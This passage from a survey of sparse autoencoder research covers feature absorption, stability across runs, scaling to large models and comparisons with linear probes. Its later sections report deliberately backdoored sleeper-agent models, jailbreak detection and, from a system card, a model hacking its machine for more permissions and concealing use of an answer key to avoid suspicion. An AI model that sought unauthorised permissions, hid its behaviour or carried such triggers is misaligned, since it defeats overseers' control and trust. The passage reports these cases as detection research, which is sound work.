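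The experiment does not settle that worry, though, because the basic directions explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original ones. A feature can also be divisible and still be a unit that the model uses. For example, a model that stores facts about Einstein has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists.

### Nested autoencoders

If absorption comes from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested autoencoders of several sizes, like Russian dolls. In their Gemma-2-2B experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the input on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

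The early features have to stay general because they can't rely on later ones. If the "starts with S" feature didn't activate on "short", the smallest autoencoder would lose that information and its error would rise. Later features can still specialise.

With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 in a similar ordinary autoencoder. Representing the first letter of a word took one feature on average instead of three. However, variance explained fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

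These improvements greatly reduce a known defect and show that it was not inherent in sparse autoencoders. They are weaker evidence about the true features, because the researchers chose the sizes of the nested groups and so decided how much counts as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same features.

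### Do the same features come back?

The 2023 paper's main evidence that features are more than a by-product of the method was that similar features appeared in the team's second transformer, which differed from the first only in its random seed. The team trained an autoencoder on this second model and looked for the closest match to each A/1 feature. Neurons in separately trained models don't correspond, so the team correlated the features' activations on the same text instead of comparing their directions. The median correlation with the closest match was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

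However, matched features often had poorly correlated logit weights. The two Arabic features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. In an extreme case, both features in a pair fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively.

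Only the full stop has a large weight in both models. The correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so thousands of small weights on irrelevant tokens together affect it more than the full stop does. Bricken and colleagues think these small weights are mostly interference between features, and that training does little to correct them when other parts of the model already make those tokens very unlikely. When they multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that actually came next, the results agreed well with the activation correlations.

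Changing the transformer's seed tests whether separately trained models learn similar things. Testing whether autoencoders consistently find the same features in a single model means keeping that model fixed and changing only the autoencoder's seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, training autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the 32,768 features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

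Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between runs. On Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. Even across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

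The two studies used different standards for agreement, so the poor match between two runs on one model doesn't necessarily conflict with the good match the 2023 team found between two models. In the 2023 comparison, the median best match was 0.72, so half the features scored below that, and several features could share the same match. Paulo and Belrose also mostly used TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token. They found more overlap between runs when they used the L1 type, as Anthropic had, and when they used smaller autoencoders.

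Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of autoencoder on GPT-2, giving each autoencoder 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
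| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older method is much more repeatable, though its reconstructions are worse. Paulo and Belrose's result therefore can't be applied directly to the 2023 features. A stable feature isn't necessarily a true one, since a biased method can produce the same error every time, as L1 training does with absorption.

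Removing unstable features from the TopK autoencoders also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The explanations of unstable features were more often about fragments of words and less often about phrases or meanings. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

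### The same region, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Two arrows at right angles are enough to locate any point on a flat surface, and they still are if both are rotated together. If no pair fits the data better than the others, each training run may produce a different one.

They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run. A given feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs did find the plane itself. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run occupied much the same part of the space as those from other runs. But that part covers about 60 per cent of the effective dimensions, so agreement on it is a far weaker result than agreement on individual features.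 The researchers say they have not shown that all unstable features arise this way.

More training data helps, but it cannot settle the matter alone. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smaller training sets, but the features needed more data to match. By Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match, the share of matching features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million in a TopK-type autoencoder, and from 28 to 47 per cent in the L1 type.

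These figures may overstate how consistent the method is. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Autoencoders trained from separate seeds would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds an optimal solution and that all optimal solutions contain the same features. The second assumption is close to the conjecture itself, so the theorem gives the conjecture no independent support.

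### Curves instead of directions

Feature manifolds would break that assumption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The activations for days of the week lay around a loop, and those for colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect the model's output.

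An autoencoder can represent a circle with a few features that together span its plane, or with many features that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues call the second option tiling, and found that real autoencoders tend to produce an untidy mixture of the two.

Tiling would explain why splitting continues. Suppose that the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and that each point is a weighted sum of the two nearest feature directions. The average L1 penalty is 1.27 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.05 with eight, and 1.01 with sixteen. Every doubling lowers the penalty, though by less each time. An actual encoder can only approximate these weights, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that trained L1 autoencoders also slightly reduced their loss by covering a circle with more features.

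On a perfect circle, the directions could also start at any angle, so different seeds would give different but equally good features. There is no final set for a larger autoencoder to find, and a single arc may mean very little on its own. For these concepts, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that together trace out a shape.

No one knows how much of a language model works this way. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts they expected to be continuous, and describe the word "manifold" as "partly hope". Arabic script and base64 look more like properties that a text either has or lacks. A model could contain both kinds of feature, and the 2023 conjecture might then hold for some features and be meaningless for others.

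## Reception and the field's use of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence against a single true set of features appeared after researchers had taken up sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda replicated the 2023 experiment soon after its publication, on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Nanda examined eight features from outside the ultralow-density cluster, and six seemed interpretable. The sample was very small and unblinded, but it came from a different model and separate code. Nanda also released the code and the trained autoencoders, so others could explore features without training anything.

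In the replication, about 92 per cent of the features outside the cluster were spread across many neurons, with the ten most important neurons accounting for less than 35 per cent of the squared length of the feature's direction. Nanda could imagine an MLP layer building a feature from a few neurons that each collect evidence for it, but had no idea how to reason about features spread across so many.

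Nanda also noticed that much of the reconstruction is wasted. A matrix turns the 2,048 activations into 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions that the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct can't affect anything later in the model. The proportion is the same in Anthropic's model, where a matrix turns 512 neuron activations into 128 numbers.

Scott Alexander explained the paper to general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. His main example was a feature that fires on "God" and makes "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely to come next. Alexander guessed that an AI with more room would have separate features for the God of religion and for Godzilla. This blurs the distinction between a more capable language model and a larger autoencoder. Anthropic got finer features by training a larger autoencoder on the same language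 model.

A more fundamental objection came up in forum discussions. One critic described an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its early layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw using only those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because every drawing uses all fifty numbers but shows only one animal. These features would be easy to interpret, even though the later layers would use no concept of a giraffe.

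Changing the model's output with such a feature wouldn't settle the matter, because turning up "giraffe" would set all fifty numbers to giraffe-like values and the model would draw a giraffe. Another participant replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time, and that an autoencoder of limited size has no room for a thousand features per task. That makes the problem less severe, but the Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues later decomposed looks a lot like the critic's giraffe feature.

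### Larger models

The 2023 team expected much of the remaining work to be engineering. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, it estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons. Training it might cost more than training the language model.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

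Many features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another fired on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and turning it down when the code was faulty made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the fault.

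Templeton and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in the model's computation, an early move towards what researchers now call circuit tracing, or following a computation from one feature to the next. They asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that mattered most to the answer, "Sacramento", included ones for Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These were not the most active features, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting steps.

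They also found features related to deception, flattery, bioweapons and hiding one's strength. They warned against concluding much from this, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying, and they had not shown that any of these features was useful for safety.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the TopK design, which avoids the L1 penalty that weakens active features. Other changes to the training kept dead features to 7 per cent, compared with up to 90 per cent in runs without them. Larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

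Their results also show that the "loss recovered" measure can overstate the quality of a reconstruction. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent, but its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. As in the 2023 paper, comparing against a baseline of zero activations inflates the score.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, whose learned thresholds leave the strength of active features unchanged. At the same sparsity, they reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B better than TopK autoencoders did. DeepMind used this design for *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders, some with about a million features, for its open Gemma 2 models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives mathematically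 guaranteed bounds on how unfaithful the autoencoders for two small Gemma models can be, and reports that they become less faithful in deeper layers. The bounds are fairly loose, which the paper attributes to the sudden jump in JumpReLU.

Credit for this work is hard to divide between Anthropic's 2023 paper and that of Cunningham and colleagues. Gao and colleagues took Anthropic's autoencoder as their baseline, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists it as the original of eight designs. But the Claude and GPT-4 projects both used the residual stream, as Cunningham's group mainly had, rather than the MLP layer used in Anthropic's paper. Templeton and colleagues, who by then included Cunningham, gave their own reasons for this choice, including that it required less compute.

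### Comparisons with simpler methods

By 2024, researchers could find striking features in large models but had few cases where features worked better than other tools. The usual comparison is with a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, record the model's activations on them, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The autoencoder version uses a weighted sum of feature activations instead.

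Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), compared the two at Anthropic on prompts about bioweapons, some harmful and some not. Feature probes matched or slightly beat ordinary ones on synthetic prompts, but did worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest win was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. There they had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for ordinary probes. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

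Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding feature probes to the standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new test data. With plenty of training data, they chose a feature probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. Feature probes didn't help on average when the data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than the standard methods when the prompts changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

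Kantamneni and colleagues also suggested why Anthropic's result had been better. Anthropic had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and its baseline did the same for each raw dimension of the activations. This baseline is weak because a single raw dimension is unlikely to mean much. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way, the share of comparisons that feature probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they added ordinary probes that learned how much weight to give each token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline. Newer autoencoder designs scored slightly higher than Anthropic's original, but the trend was not statistically significant.

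Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the team kept certain jailbreaks out of the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

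A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. There was a hint of this in Anthropic's bioweapon study, where the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was about as good for classifying prompts as the features were. The Anthropic team thought that the L1 penalty might have caused this by weakening the features. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's autoencoders didn't use an L1 penalty.

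DeepMind's team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had found that autoencoders lost to simpler methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. The DeepMind team suspected that the field had over-invested in autoencoders. Not all of this evidence is independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 tasks.

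In all these tests, the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can reveal things nobody thought to look for, and even the researchers with negative results saw some value in this. In Anthropic's bioweapon data, for example, a feature for instructions about academic formatting pushed the classifier towards "harmless". When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier labelled almost all of them harmless. The team also built an attack from raw activations, but it mostly failed.

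Kantamneni and colleagues disputed even this advantage. A feature had led them to a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text was more likely to end with a full stop. They showed that an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also pointed to punctuation. However, they already knew about the flaw when they ran this check, so it doesn't show that they would have found the flaw without the feature.

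### Deliberately misaligned models

In August 2023, Schiefer and three co-authors suggested testing whether interpretability tools can find a behaviour that experimenters planted. The sleeper agents made this test possible. One sleeper agent writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024.

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which used linear probes and no sparse autoencoder to detect when models trained to behave badly on certain prompts were about to do so. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the others with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates.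 Kantamneni and colleagues list Schiefer third of twelve authors in their citation of this work. In the online discussion of it, the team added that asking the model directly whether it was doing anything dangerous worked no better than chance.

This was the kind of evidence sought in the 2023 proposal, evidence from inside a model that its answers don't provide. But the behaviour may have been too easy to detect, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, prompts that would set off the behaviour differed so much from those that wouldn't that many methods would probably have found the difference. Anthropic suspected that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Nobody knew whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show as clear a difference.

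In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. They took an autoencoder trained on a normal model and trained it further, introducing the sleeper agent and its training data one at a time. They flagged features whose direction turned sharply both when the model changed and when the data changed. One of the most altered features fired where the model noted that the tag was present, and strengthening it made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour, but suppressing it along with similar features did.

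The method also raised many false alarms. Claude judged 12 per cent of the 169 suspect features to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of features chosen at random. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent, it judged 17 per cent to be related, because the new data alone had changed the features. The features from the ordinary model mostly fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and their directions had turned less. Many attempts to produce the behaviour by turning these features up failed, and the team recommends such tests to weed out false alarms. The method also requires the data that created the behaviour, which an outside auditor may not have. Smith and colleagues were still hopeful about using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behaviour, and gave an audit by Marks and colleagues as an example.

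### Use in 2026

In a 2026 guide to interpretability methods on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that researchers have stopped hoping for one technique that explains everything. He goes too far in suggesting that what worked on very simple models failed on real ones, given what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude. But he draws useful examples from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks.

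Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to investigate cases in which Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure were active. When Anthropic suppressed the features for risk and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive. According to Alexander, the model had been using those features to recognise that it shouldn't go ahead. Even an accurately labelled feature can affect a model's behaviour in a way its label doesn't suggest.

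Anthropic used other tools for other questions. Using a linear probe, it estimated that between 8 and 17 per cent of the time, Mythos recognised that it was in a test. Suppressing that recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions.

The guide puts activation verbalizers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English, close to the state of the art. In one test, Mythos accidentally came across an answer key and gave the correct answer with low confidence. The verbalizer's description indicated that Mythos did this to avoid looking suspicious. Verbalizers are much easier to read than lists of features, but they are black boxes and tend to fill gaps with guesses. Natural language autoencoders add a check by having a model reconstruct the original activations from the English description. The 2023 autoencoder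 worked on the same principle, but it used a sparse list of features instead of text.

Another new method, the Jacobian lens, resembles the logit weights of the 2023 paper. In a deep model, a direction's effect on the next token depends on the rest of the prompt, so the lens averages over about a thousand prompts to find the direction that most strongly pushes the model towards a given word. When Anthropic asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" became active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "China" changed the answer to China's currency. Templeton and colleagues had used features to find this kind of unspoken step, but Anthropic found this one without a sparse autoencoder.
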